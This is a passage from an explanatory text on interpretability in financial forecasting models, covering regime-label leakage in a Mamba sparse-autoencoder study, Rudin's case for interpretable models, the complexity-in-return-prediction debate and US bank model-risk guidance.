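Some labels have no influence on the model. In *Information Flow and Market Risk*, Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026) forecast the volatility of eleven US stocks and tested whether financial news improved the forecasts. They also used the full sample to label periods as high or low volatility, to see when the forecasts did better or worse. The forecasting models never received these labels, which Lis and colleagues describe as a diagnostic made after the fact.

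This is a legitimate use. It showed, for example, that adding news was less harmful in the high-volatility state, although it didn't generally help there either. But such a label could not serve as a reason for a forecast. Lis and colleagues are similarly careful about SHAP, which they use to explain fitted forecasts, not to show causes or improvements in accuracy.

### Looking for regimes inside a network

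The most ambitious claim is that a network has formed its own concept of a regime. Roy and colleagues tested this on a Mamba network that used 60 days of data on a stock to forecast its return over the next five days. A Mamba network processes the days in order and keeps a running summary. At each step, a gate calculated from the new data controls how much of the old summary remains and how much new information enters.

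They searched the summary with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a longer list of internal features. In this study, only 32 could be active at once:

internal features = the 32 largest values of (encoder weights × network activity + offsets)

rebuilt activity = decoder weights × internal features + offsets

Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) explains that the method is attractive because people can inspect a few active internal features separately. The training doesn't involve regimes, so a researcher chooses a name like "bear feature" afterwards by looking at the days on which the feature is active.

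In the earlier version of this work, a classifier recovered the bull, bear and sideways regimes from the internal features with an average F1 of 1.00. That version also reported that particular layers specialised in detecting crises or filtering noise, and that certain internal features controlled how the network processed bear markets.

The perfect score came from label leakage. A hidden Markov model had produced the labels from four series: the S&P 500's daily return, its 20-day volatility, the yield-curve spread and the market's return above the risk-free rate. The network's inputs overlapped with these series, and the researchers had also trained a second output to predict the regime label. The internal features could therefore reproduce the label even if the network had learned nothing about markets on its own.

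Roy and colleagues separated the two problems with a grid of four versions:

| | Overlapping inputs kept | Overlapping inputs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict the label | 1.00 | about 0.37–0.40 |
| Not trained to predict it | about 0.37–0.40 | 0.398 |

Only the combination produced the perfect score. A developer who removed one source of leakage without trying the other versions could easily have misjudged the cause. Testing on later years wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the overlap is the same in every year. The original result had also passed tests on separate crises.

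The researchers then compared the internal features with other sources of the same information. They also tried an independent label, built from indicators that the network did not receive. All the scores are F1:

| What the classifier read | Original label | Independent label |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs (logistic regression) | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Internal features, trained network | 0.398 | 0.343 |
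| Internal features, untrained network | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Activity of the trained network | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| Random baseline | 0.077 | 0.315 |

For the original label, a simple formula applied to the raw inputs did better than the internal features, and an untrained network did nearly as well. For the independent label, every method was close to chance. If that label can't be recovered from the raw inputs, no network could extract it from them, so the second result is weak evidence about this particular network. A more useful test would use a label that a good method can recover from the inputs but an untrained network can't.

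The random baseline of 0.077 is also too low to represent chance, because guessing each of three regimes equally often gives an average F1 of at least about 0.17, however common each regime is. The untrained network is therefore the better comparison for the original label.

### The withdrawn claims and what remained

Roy and colleagues withdrew all five of their original findings. The claim about bear-market processing had rested on ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. They had switched off the internal features that differed most between regimes and found a much larger effect in bear markets. But choosing features by regime already made a difference between regimes likely. When they switched off the features that varied most overall, the network's activity changed almost equally in bear, sideways and bull markets (0.995, 0.990 and 0.982 on their scale).

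Switching off all the active internal features in the last layer raised the forecast's mean squared error by 0.122, compared with 0.00002 for the same number of randomly chosen features. This shows that the active features affect the output, but it can't show that the network uses a market regime. The original error was only about 0.002, so switching the features off increased it more than sixtyfold and probably broke the forecast altogether. Fewer than 70 of the thousands of features in each layer were active, so a random selection may have contained few or none of them.

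The layers' supposed specialities also disappeared. In the first layer, the gate's average value was 0.725 in bear markets and 0.718 in bull markets, and the gaps in the other layers were similarly small. An alarm for regime changes, originally reported to have 100% precision, had a precision of 2.2%, compared with 2.1% for random timing.

A few internal features did track financial stress. One had a correlation of 0.79 with a financial stress index from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and another had a correlation of 0.72 with US recessions. Neither series was an input, but the network received volatility data. Volatility tends to rise during financial stress and recessions, and Roy and colleagues think the features may simply encode it. Internal features showed little relationship with two other indicators of market fear. Repeating the search in the untrained network would help show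 whether training created these correlations.

### How far the Mamba result goes

The network had no skill at predicting returns. Its R² was about −0.008, slightly worse than always guessing the average. Such a network is unlikely to represent regimes, so this study can't show that a skilled network lacks them. It does show that the way researchers set up a test can produce a perfect score on its own.

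The paper also contains inconsistencies, some of which affect how to read it. It describes the VIX as one of the inputs used to define the labels, but the definition uses the 20-day volatility of the S&P 500. The network still received that volatility, so some leakage remained in the "controlled" version. Since leakage tends to raise the score, the fall to 0.398 is more convincing.

Elsewhere, the text describes 0.398 as below 0.346. It says the researchers removed survivorship bias (the distortion from studying only companies that lasted), but later lists it as a limitation. It also calls the effect of regime on the gate small, although regime accounts for up to 17% of the gate's variation, which is large by the usual standards. There is some basis for calling the effect small, because the gate hardly varies at all, but only changing the gate and rerunning the forecast would show whether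 the effect matters.

The reported accuracy of 77.6% and F1 of 0.398 may both be correct. If one regime dominates the test days, a classifier can be right most of the time by predicting that regime and still do badly on the other two, which would lower an F1 averaged across regimes.

Results from sparse autoencoders are also uncertain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial data with known internal features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, despite reproducing about 71% of the data's variation. On real networks, random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Even random networks can yield readable internal features, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests this is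 because they preserve structure already present in the inputs.

The result can also change from one autoencoder to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that internal features found by only one of two autoencoders are often easy to interpret too, so a convincing "bear feature" might be missing from a second run. Researchers can at least search for features without using data from the test period. The autoencoder in *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026), built for a network that reads stock charts, was trained on data from 1993 to 2000 and left unchanged for the test period that began in 2001.

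### What a faithful regime claim must show

A claim about a concept inside a market model can pass much stricter tests. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) trained a newer Mamba network on the stream of orders, cancellations and trades in eight large US stocks. They then checked its memory for order-flow imbalance, a measure of whether buying or selling pressure is stronger. A simple formula applied to the memory recovered this measure with an R² of 0.59. The R² was 0.01 for an untrained copy of the network and 0.12 for a formula applied to the current list of outstanding orders.

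Order-flow imbalance can be calculated from the messages the network received, so the target and the inputs overlap here too. The overlap is less of a problem because Mohl and colleagues claim that the network learned to calculate a known quantity, and the comparison with an untrained copy shows that training was necessary. The overlap would invalidate a claim that the network had discovered a regime independently of the data used to define it.

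To test whether the network uses this measure, Mohl and colleagues pushed its memory towards stronger buying or selling pressure and recorded its forecast of the next message. The probability of a buy order ranged from 0.42 to 0.61, a larger response than they got from any of 30 comparison pushes of the same size, built from shuffled labels. Pushing the memory towards turbulence widened the forecast of the next price, but when the network then generated 50 messages, prices were no more volatile than in the comparison.

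The network's accurate internal picture of the current market did not make it good at forecasting, so such a picture is not evidence of forecasting skill. A formula that used the network's memory explained about 4% of the variation in the next short-term price move, no better than one that used the visible orders.

Researchers can check a model against the true hidden state in a simulated market. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, trained small networks on simulated returns whose volatility process they specified. Simple formulas recovered the next day's hidden volatility from the networks' activity with an R² of about 0.80 to 0.91. In one version, the best formula reached 0.88 but the network's own output layer reached only 0.75, so the network held more information about volatility than its forecast used. The simulated volatility moved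 in long, smooth cycles, which made it much easier to follow than real volatility.

An experiment that changes a network's activity needs a suitable comparison to show that a market regime label explains what the network does. In *time2time*, Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) took the average and spread of a forecasting network's activity during a crash and imposed them on its activity during a calm period. The forecast turned sharply downwards, which they regard as causal evidence that the network has a concept of a market crash. But a network that only recognised steep falls in any series would probably respond the same way. Repeating the test with activity from a steeply falling temperature series would help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also found that activity from the 2020 crash had a milder effect than activity from the 2000 and 2008 crashes, but their 2020 window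 runs until June, when the index had already recovered.

The evidence a developer needs therefore depends on how the label relates to the model:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The label selects the trade | Changing only the regime probability changes the allocation as the formula implies | The allocation stays the same |
| The label describes the market | The label uses only data available on the day, and its name fits outside data such as recessions | The name fits another regime better, or changes meaning after refitting |
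| The network contains the regime | The trained network reveals the regime much better than an untrained copy, and altering it moves the output as the name implies | Raw inputs or an untrained copy do as well, or random changes of equal size have the same effect |

In each case, the developer has to define the name in measurable terms, since no test can confirm or refute "bear" by itself. If the invented network used the two-state model from the start of this section, an accurate line might be "74% probability of the high-volatility state (daily moves of about 2.5%), estimated at the close from past data only; at a probability of 10%, the bond allocation would have been 45% instead of 60%." A validator could check the first half of that line against the returns and the second by rerunning the network.

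## Whether transparency costs accuracy

Most of the tests described so far are necessary because nobody can read the network. A developer can avoid many of them by building an inherently interpretable model, which a person can check directly. The usual objection is that such models are less accurate, so a fund would earn lower returns or a bank would make more bad loans.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

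In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that there is always a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than post hoc explanations of black boxes.

One premise is that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and a user who can't tell which decisions it gets wrong has little reason to trust it on any of them. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while using different features. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in US data, so a formula based on race can imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history.

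This premise holds for explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but not for answers to narrower questions. "With average volatility, the bond allocation would be 45%" can be exactly true, and anyone can check it by rerunning the network. Such an answer is still incomplete, which Rudin raises as a separate objection to explanations. Her example is a pair of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's classification. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost the same, so they can't explain why the network assigned one label rather than the other.

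Another premise is that the accuracy gap is often small, particularly for structured data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or missed payments. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. If a fund works this way, each revision it makes after looking at past returns leaves less untouched data for a fair test.

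Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It has more than 130 inputs, but three rules about age, sex and previous offences predict about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. However, COMPAS isn't a machine-learning model, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy added no accuracy, not that complexity adds none. Rudin also says that standard machine-learning methods do about equally well on this problem, which is more relevant to whether complexity improves accuracy.

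The argument also depends on being able to find readable models. Rudin reasons that if a pattern is strong enough for a black box to use, a readable model might use it too. This has some statistical support, because when many different models predict about equally well, as the Bank of England paper's credit-card networks did, at least one of them is more likely to be simple. Financial data are noisy, which allows more of these near-ties, so finance should be a good place to look for simple models. But noise also makes it hard to tell whether a simple model is as accurate as the others.

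Finding it can take a lot of work. The program that produced the three rules, CORELS, minimises

fraction of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Searching all possible lists would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical shortcuts, which solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Analysts also need enough knowledge of the field to decide what counts as readable. Rudin accepts these costs and argues that a flawed model costs more when the stakes are high.

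She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were. A bank could adopt the weaker proposal now as an internal rule, and would learn how much accuracy, if any, its black box added.

Rudin, whose work includes financial risk assessment, has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a fully black-box model, though she doesn't rule one out. Forecasting returns is a hard case for her argument because the signal is so weak that even a small loss of accuracy could remove most of it.

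### How readable models work

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

prediction = constant + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

The developer can fit the curves with many small decision trees that each use one feature, or with a small network for each feature. Unlike the straight lines of a linear formula, the curves can bend and jump. If the invented fund used an additive model, a manager could look up this month's volatility on a chart and read off "9 points of bonds". Nobody would have to estimate that figure, because it is a step in the model's own arithmetic. (If each curve averages zero over the data, the figure is also the feature's interventional Shapley value.)

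The weakness of additive models is joint effects. Suppose a fund should sell only when several warning signs are all high, each sign is high half the time, and the signs are independent. The best possible additive model captures only part of the variation in the right answer, and so does one that also has a term for every pair of features:

| Signs that must all be high | Additive model | Additive model with pairs |
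|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 43% | 86% |
| 4 | 27% | 67% |

An additive model without pairwise terms does even worse when an effect reverses. If high momentum predicts gains in calm markets and equally large losses in turbulent ones, and both kinds of market are equally common, the model captures none of this effect. People can read a pairwise term from a coloured grid, but they won't read thousands of grids, so the developer has to choose a few pairs.

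A concept-bottleneck network first converts its inputs into a few quantities that people have named in advance, then forecasts from those quantities alone. If the forecast is a weighted sum of them, a person can follow how it was calculated and overwrite a quantity that looks wrong. But the step from inputs to named quantities is usually as hard to interpret as any other network.

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula built from simple operations such as averages, ratios and differences. An invented result might be:

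bond allocation = 40% + 2 × (volatility − 15%) − 0.5 × six-month return

Anyone can check this with a calculator. But the search may try millions of formulas, so a short, sensible-looking one can still fit past returns by chance.

### Forecasting returns through analysts' opinions

Kim, Jeong and Jang's *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025) presents a concept-bottleneck network called the Consensus-Bottleneck Asset Pricing Model. Its concepts are nine measures of what stock analysts think, such as their average forecast of earnings per share and how much they disagree. The idea is that analysts have already sifted the available information, so a network that has to predict returns through these measures should learn fewer spurious patterns.

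The data cover 4,683 US companies from 1994 to 2023. The network receives 114 features of each company and 123 economic indicators, which another network compresses into 32 numbers. It doesn't receive the analysts' figures, but learns to predict them. A weighted sum of the nine predictions then gives the return forecast. Training minimises

return error + λ × (sum of the errors on the nine analyst measures)

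With λ = 0, the network ignores the analysts and only tries to forecast returns. Higher values put more emphasis on matching the names. The out-of-sample R² for returns depended on how far ahead the network was forecasting:

| Horizon | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.72% | 0.41% | −0.03% |
| Three months | 3.37% | 3.35% | 3.95% |
| Six months | 4.34% | 6.56% | 5.95% |
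| One year | 7.63% | 10.46% | 9.37% |

Matching the analysts made one-month forecasts worse but six-month and one-year forecasts better, an improvement that Kim and colleagues call an "interpretability-accuracy amplification effect". They suggest that analysts' opinions reflect slow-moving fundamentals, which matter for yearly returns but are obscured by noise over a single month. Alternatively, any sensible extra task may stop the network from fitting noise. To distinguish the two explanations, they could train the network to predict nine company features unrelated to analysts and see whether the yearly forecasts improve as much.

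The better forecasts also made more money. Each month, a portfolio bought the 10% of stocks with the highest yearly forecasts and shorted the 10% with the lowest. Its Sharpe ratio rose from 1.10 with λ = 0 to 1.44 with λ = 0.3, or from 0.88 to 1.22 after trading costs of 0.5%. But the readable version had a larger worst monthly loss, which rose from 9.9% with λ = 0 to 12.8% with λ = 0.3 and 18.9% with λ = 1.

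The yearly result calls for caution because the test covers ten years, so it contains only ten yearly returns that don't overlap. R² is also measured against a forecast of zero rather than the average return. If yearly returns averaged 8% with a standard deviation of 40%, a model that always forecast 8% would score 3.8% without distinguishing between companies or years. The portfolio results are more persuasive on this point, because a constant forecast can't rank stocks.

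The gain depends on the compressed economic data too. With 8 numbers instead of 32, every version did worse than forecasting zero, and learning from analysts made matters worse. With 16 or 64 numbers the gain was still there, but R² at λ = 0.3 was only 3.70% or 4.44%. Kim and colleagues give this comparison as their reason for using 32, and it comes from the test data, so 10.46% is probably optimistic. (The same table lists the yearly benchmark as 4.34% instead of 7.63%. That is also the six-month benchmark, so it may be a copying error.)

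The benchmark appears to have the same design as the readable model, with everything passing through nine units and a weighted sum. The experiment therefore tests whether naming the units reduces accuracy. It can't show that the readable model would beat a network with an unrestricted design.

### Whether the named layer carries the decision

All the information in Kim and colleagues' forecast has to pass through the nine named units, but a unit can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. This can happen because training rewards each unit for helping to forecast returns as well as for matching its label. For example, a unit called "disagreement between analysts" could follow real disagreement closely while tiny variations in its value carry information about momentum. The final formula could then amplify those variations with a large coefficient.

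The unit for changes in analysts' recommendations looks like an example of this. With λ = 1, it had an R² of −0.16% against the real changes, so it didn't track them at all. A score so close to zero also implies that the unit barely moved compared with the real figures. Yet when Kim and colleagues regressed yearly returns on the nine units, this one had the strongest statistical link to returns, with a coefficient of −3.91. The coefficient on the real recommendation changes was +0.03, so a manager who assumed the unit measured what its name describes would get even the direction of the relationship wrong.

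Other units matched their names better. The unit for forecast earnings per share explained 71% of the variation in the real figure, and the one for disagreement explained 39%. The average over all nine units was 24%, and it was 16% at λ = 0.3, the setting with the best yearly forecasts. A low figure doesn't prove that a unit represents something other than its name suggests, since nobody could predict analysts' opinions perfectly from public data. Even when Kim and colleagues trained the network on the analysts' figures alone, it explained only 30% of the variation in those figures.

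The comparison with the real analyst figures is more worrying. In the training data, those figures explained 0.4% of the variation in yearly returns, while the network's versions explained 8.35%. Removing noise from the analysts' opinions could account for some of the improvement. But the network had also learned to forecast these same returns, so its units presumably contain return information that the analysts' figures don't. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the units are "not one-to-one reconstructions of analyst beliefs" and advise considering how well each unit fits its label when interpreting its coefficient.

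A developer can test for this by training the named units on their labels alone, freezing them, and then fitting the weighted sum to returns. The units are then never trained to carry other information that helps predict returns. If the forecasts are about as accurate as the original network's, the named concepts are enough. If they are much worse, the original network was relying on information that the names don't describe. Kim and colleagues trained the label-only version but did not report return forecasts from it. A quicker check is to fix one unit at its average and measure how much accuracy falls. If accuracy falls a lot and the unit doesn't match its label, the explanation is wrong about a unit that the forecasts depend on.

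In other designs, the readable part may not be on the path to the forecast at all. Ray (2026), in *ARTEMIS*, describes a trading network with a "symbolic bottleneck" that produces readable formulas, and says that this provides inherent transparency, unlike post hoc explanation. But according to the published algorithm, the developer first trains the network, then freezes it and fits a formula to imitate its output:

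formula error = average of (formula's forecast − network's forecast)² + penalty for a long formula

The frozen network still produces the forecasts for new data. Deleting the formula would not change them, so the formula is a post hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection to imitations applies in full. Another passage in the paper is less clear about what produces the final forecast.

Ray could settle whether transparency reduces accuracy by making the forecasts with the formula and comparing their accuracy with the network's. Any shortfall would be the accuracy lost to transparency, and if there were none, nobody would need the network. The main results don't include this test, a score for how closely the formula matches the network, or an example of a formula.

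The accuracy results don't support the claim of transparency "without sacrificing performance" either. Ray's main success is on a simulated market crash, where ARTEMIS predicted the right direction 64.96% of the time. A competing network scored 35.04%, and so did a simple network in another of Ray's tests. The two scores add up to exactly 100%. The obvious explanation is that 64.96% of the test cases went the same way, ARTEMIS always predicted that direction, and the other networks always predicted the opposite, so always guessing that direction would have done as well as ARTEMIS. On temperature data, the paper's summary says ARTEMIS had the best result, at 96.0%, but its table lists ARTEMIS at 86.0% and a standard Transformer network at 92.2%. On two sets of real market data, other networks predicted direction better than ARTEMIS.

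### The case for complexity in return forecasting

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) takes almost the opposite position to Rudin. It proves, under the assumptions of its theory, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations can do better. If this applies to real markets, a fund that insists on a short formula gives up returns.

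Their best-known test forecasts the US stock market from 15 variables, such as the dividend-price ratio and last month's return. The model turns these into as many as 12,000 "random features", each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the 15 variables. It then fits one coefficient per feature, using only the last 12 months of returns. With so many coefficients, infinitely many combinations fit the 12 returns perfectly, and in its most extreme version the method chooses the combination with the smallest coefficients. The resulting strategy for moving in and out of the market did well out-of-sample, even though one would expect such a model to fit noise and fail on new data.

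Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what this extreme version computes. Whenever a linear model has more features than observations, and chooses its coefficients this way, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns it was trained on:

forecast = w₁ × latest monthly return + w₂ × the one before + … + w₁₂ × the oldest

The weights depend on how similar each past month was to the present one. With thousands of random features, similarity is very nearly

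similarity = exp(−2 × distance²)

where distance measures how far apart the 15 variables were in the two months. (The weights also allow for similarity among the past months themselves.) Most of the variables change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the latest ones, and the model buys after recent gains. If the variables become twice as volatile, a typical distance might grow from 0.5 to 1, and similarity falls from 0.61 to 0.14. The model therefore makes smaller bets in turbulent periods. Investors already know this strategy as momentum with volatility timing.

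None of this requires the model to learn that momentum is profitable. Nagel showed this by adding an artificial component to market returns so that gains tended to reverse. A model that learned from its data should have bet on reversals, but this one still followed momentum and earned negative risk-adjusted returns. In another test, he removed most of the predictive information from the 15 variables without changing how slowly they moved or how volatile they were, and the strategy performed nearly as well as before.

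He also built a readable replacement, which gives the last 12 monthly returns steadily declining weights and divides the result by the recent volatility of the variables. It performed about as well as the 12,000 features and accounted for most of their risk-adjusted return.

The example also shows how feature shares can mislead. Someone who applied SHAP to the 15 variables would get percentages for dividends, interest rates and so on, and could easily use them to explain the model in economic terms. The percentages might be correct, but they wouldn't reveal that the model was following recent returns, because most of those returns are in the training data and not among the features.

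According to Nagel, Berk objected that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random draws, which no investor could have earned. Buncic found that the benefit of complexity disappears if one averages the forecasts from the different draws before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many simple models produces a complex one. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) examined versions that penalise large coefficients. Under an extreme penalty, the forecasts of the 12,000-feature model had a correlation of 1.00 with the historical average return, and the paper attributes the model's performance to this convergence. This is compatible with Nagel's result, because he studied the version with no penalty.

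Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, respond that the criticisms have little bearing on the theory or the original findings. They usefully distinguish a model's "nominal" complexity from its "effective" complexity. A model with 12,000 coefficients that can only reweight 12 returns is much simpler than it looks. But that simplicity also weakens the case against readable models, since people can read 12 weights.

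Nagel's criticism doesn't refute the theorem, and it applies most clearly to very short training periods. He says that with decades of data, the same method could search for earlier months that resembled the present and learn from what followed. Models that compare thousands of companies at once may also need fewer years, although he expects the data to remain small compared with the number of possible patterns. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) uses 600 random features for 12 months of data because the empirical benefits of complexity vanish beyond 50 features per observation.

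*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares very large portfolio models that use all their random features with models that select only some of them. The selective models had lower Sharpe ratios when there were fewer features to choose from, but higher ones once the number grew large enough. Using fewer features doesn't by itself make a model readable, because each feature is still a cosine of a random sum, which is hard for a manager to interpret.

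### Small gaps in lending

Credit data are close to the structured data Rudin has in mind. Lenders have a few dozen columns with clear meanings, and many affect risk in one direction. For example, more missed payments mean more risk. An additive model, perhaps with a few pairwise interactions, should therefore be nearly as accurate as boosted trees or a deep network. The Taiwanese card data mentioned earlier are consistent with this, because the networks were at most about two percentage points more accurate than no model at all.

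However, accuracy is a poor measure when few customers default, and ranking applicants by risk slightly better can save a large lender a lot of money. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 5,000 of them would default, and each default costs £5,000. At the same approval rate, an additive model rejects 40% of the defaulters and boosted trees reject 42%. The trees prevent another 100 defaults, which saves £500,000. The lender can compare this saving with the cost of checking and defending the trees' explanations, including the cost of rejection letters that give the wrong reason.

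To compare the models fairly, the lender should tune each with equal effort and test them on the same customers, in a period later than the training data. It should also retrain each model several times with different random seeds. If the accuracy gap between the additive model and the trees is no larger than the gap between two training runs of the trees, it isn't a reason to choose the trees.

### What forecasting accuracy is worth

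For an investor, a formula converts R² into a Sharpe ratio:

SR* = √((SR² + R²) ÷ (1 − R²))

SR is the ratio from holding a constant amount of an asset, and SR* is the ratio from adjusting that amount each month according to a forecast. The formula follows from John Campbell and Samuel Thompson's *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008). R² appears in the numerator because larger bets in better months add to returns. Dividing by 1 − R² accounts for the lower risk that remains once part of the return is predictable.

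With a monthly SR of 0.15, and multiplying by √12 to get yearly figures, the results are:

| Monthly R² | Monthly SR* | Yearly SR* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.150 | 0.52 |
| 0.4% | 0.163 | 0.57 |
| 0.8% | 0.175 | 0.61 |

If a readable model halves R² from 0.8% to 0.4%, the annual Sharpe ratio falls by about 0.04, or roughly £400,000 a year for a £100 million fund with 10% volatility. R² fell by a similar amount in Kim and colleagues' one-month forecasts, from 0.72% to 0.41%. By comparison, trading costs of only 0.25% lowered the Sharpe ratio of their best portfolio by 0.11.

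The loss looks small partly because most of the 0.57 SR comes from owning the asset. A fund that bets equally on rises and falls may have an SR of zero without its forecasts. Halving its R² from 0.8% to 0.4% lowers its yearly SR from 0.31 to 0.22, a fall of almost 30%. Such a fund has much more reason to choose the more accurate model.

The formula assumes that the unpredictable part of returns is equally risky every month, and that the investor knows the true R², pays no trading costs, and can borrow and bet against the asset without limit. It also assumes that the investor holds only one risky asset. A fund that spreads its bets over hundreds of stocks can earn much more from the same R², because many of the forecast errors cancel. Knowing the true R² is the hardest of these conditions to meet in practice. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) notes that the R² of return forecasts rarely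 exceeds 5%, and compares complex models with a forecast of zero. With 20 years of monthly returns on one index, a true R² of 0.8% is difficult to distinguish from zero, so a developer could hardly prove that a black box had gained the extra 0.4 percentage points.

### Where the conflict is real

The evidence that transparency conflicts with accuracy is strongest at short horizons. For one-month returns, requiring Kim and colleagues' network to use analysts' concepts removed nearly half of its small R² at λ = 0.3, and all of it at λ = 1. Their yearly results suggest that a well-chosen constraint can help, but ten years of data from one research team are too little to establish this as a rule. The choice of concepts also matters. Analysts' opinions may be the wrong concepts for predicting next month's returns, and concepts based on trading activity might reduce accuracy less.

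The type of data probably matters more than the forecast horizon. A loan application uses terms that people already understand, so a readable model loses little accuracy by relying on them. But nobody has useful names for most of the patterns that could appear in a stream of market orders. One of Ray's datasets has seven measurements for each of 600 seconds, or 4,200 numbers per forecast. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages with images but argues that developers can still build in some forms of interpretability.

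Interactions create a conflict between transparency and accuracy only if they are real, involve several features and appear often enough for a model to learn them. A simple additive model cannot represent a rule that depends on four warning signs at once. A deep network can, but if each sign is high one month in ten and the signs are independent, all four will be high together about once in 800 years, so the network may have no examples to learn from. Lenders with millions of customers, or funds that pool thousands of stocks, are better placed to benefit from complex models than someone forecasting a single index.

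The hypothetical network's complexity would be hard to justify. Because there are only three features, an additive model with all pairwise interactions could use every pattern the network could, except three-way interactions. That model needs only three curves and three grids for each asset, which a risk team could print on a few pages. The network's developer should train the additive model on the same data and show that the network still earns more after trading costs.

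## What financial regulators require

Standards from the Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors, first allowed banks to calculate capital with their own models. In a 2001 consultation, the committee warned that a "black box" that staff don't understand gives no confidence in the results. Supervisors still broadly agree, but few have written rules with deep learning in mind. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found only a handful of national authorities with guidelines on model risk, and only a couple of those guidelines mention explainability. The others include requirements that are hard to meet without explainability. For example, directors must understand the models well enough to question them, and independent validators must judge their conceptual soundness (design, assumptions and data).

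The texts also differ in legal force. Courts can enforce a law, while guidance only describes what supervisors consider good practice for banks. But guidance can have nearly the same effect if a bank needs the supervisor's permission to use a model.

### The United States

SR 11-7, a 2011 letter on the risk that a model is wrong or misused, guided American banks until April 2026, when *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

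The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, including deep networks that score borrowers or forecast returns. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, so it does not apply to a language model that picks trades and writes its own reasons for them. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

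To assess conceptual soundness, the agencies suggest examining a model's theory where that matters. For other models, they think "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical, so a validator could compare a network with a simpler model without calculating feature shares. The agencies don't name a method or set a pass mark. They expect more rigour for models that affect large portfolios, help meet regulatory requirements or manage the bank's financial risks.

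The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards, so a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring this advice. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly. A bank is therefore unlikely to get into trouble over a missing explanation until the model has caused, or could soon cause, serious harm.

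The OCC bulletin that introduced the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 2021 OCC handbook containing the most specific American text on explainability. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook required a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use, and it told examiners to check whether banks' risk ratings took explainability into account. The 2026 bulletin also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

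American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI themselves. But Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a separate dispute over how freely examiners can use their tools, in which the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise a bank formally.

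In the April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including the kinds they had left out. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by June examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, without waiting for that request. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

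The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title refers to AI in general, which an executive order had renamed. The framework covers credit decisions and market activities, but the OCC (2026) considers it most applicable to generative and agentic systems and leaves other models under the April guidance. Under the framework, controls should depend more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent with permission to make transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents.

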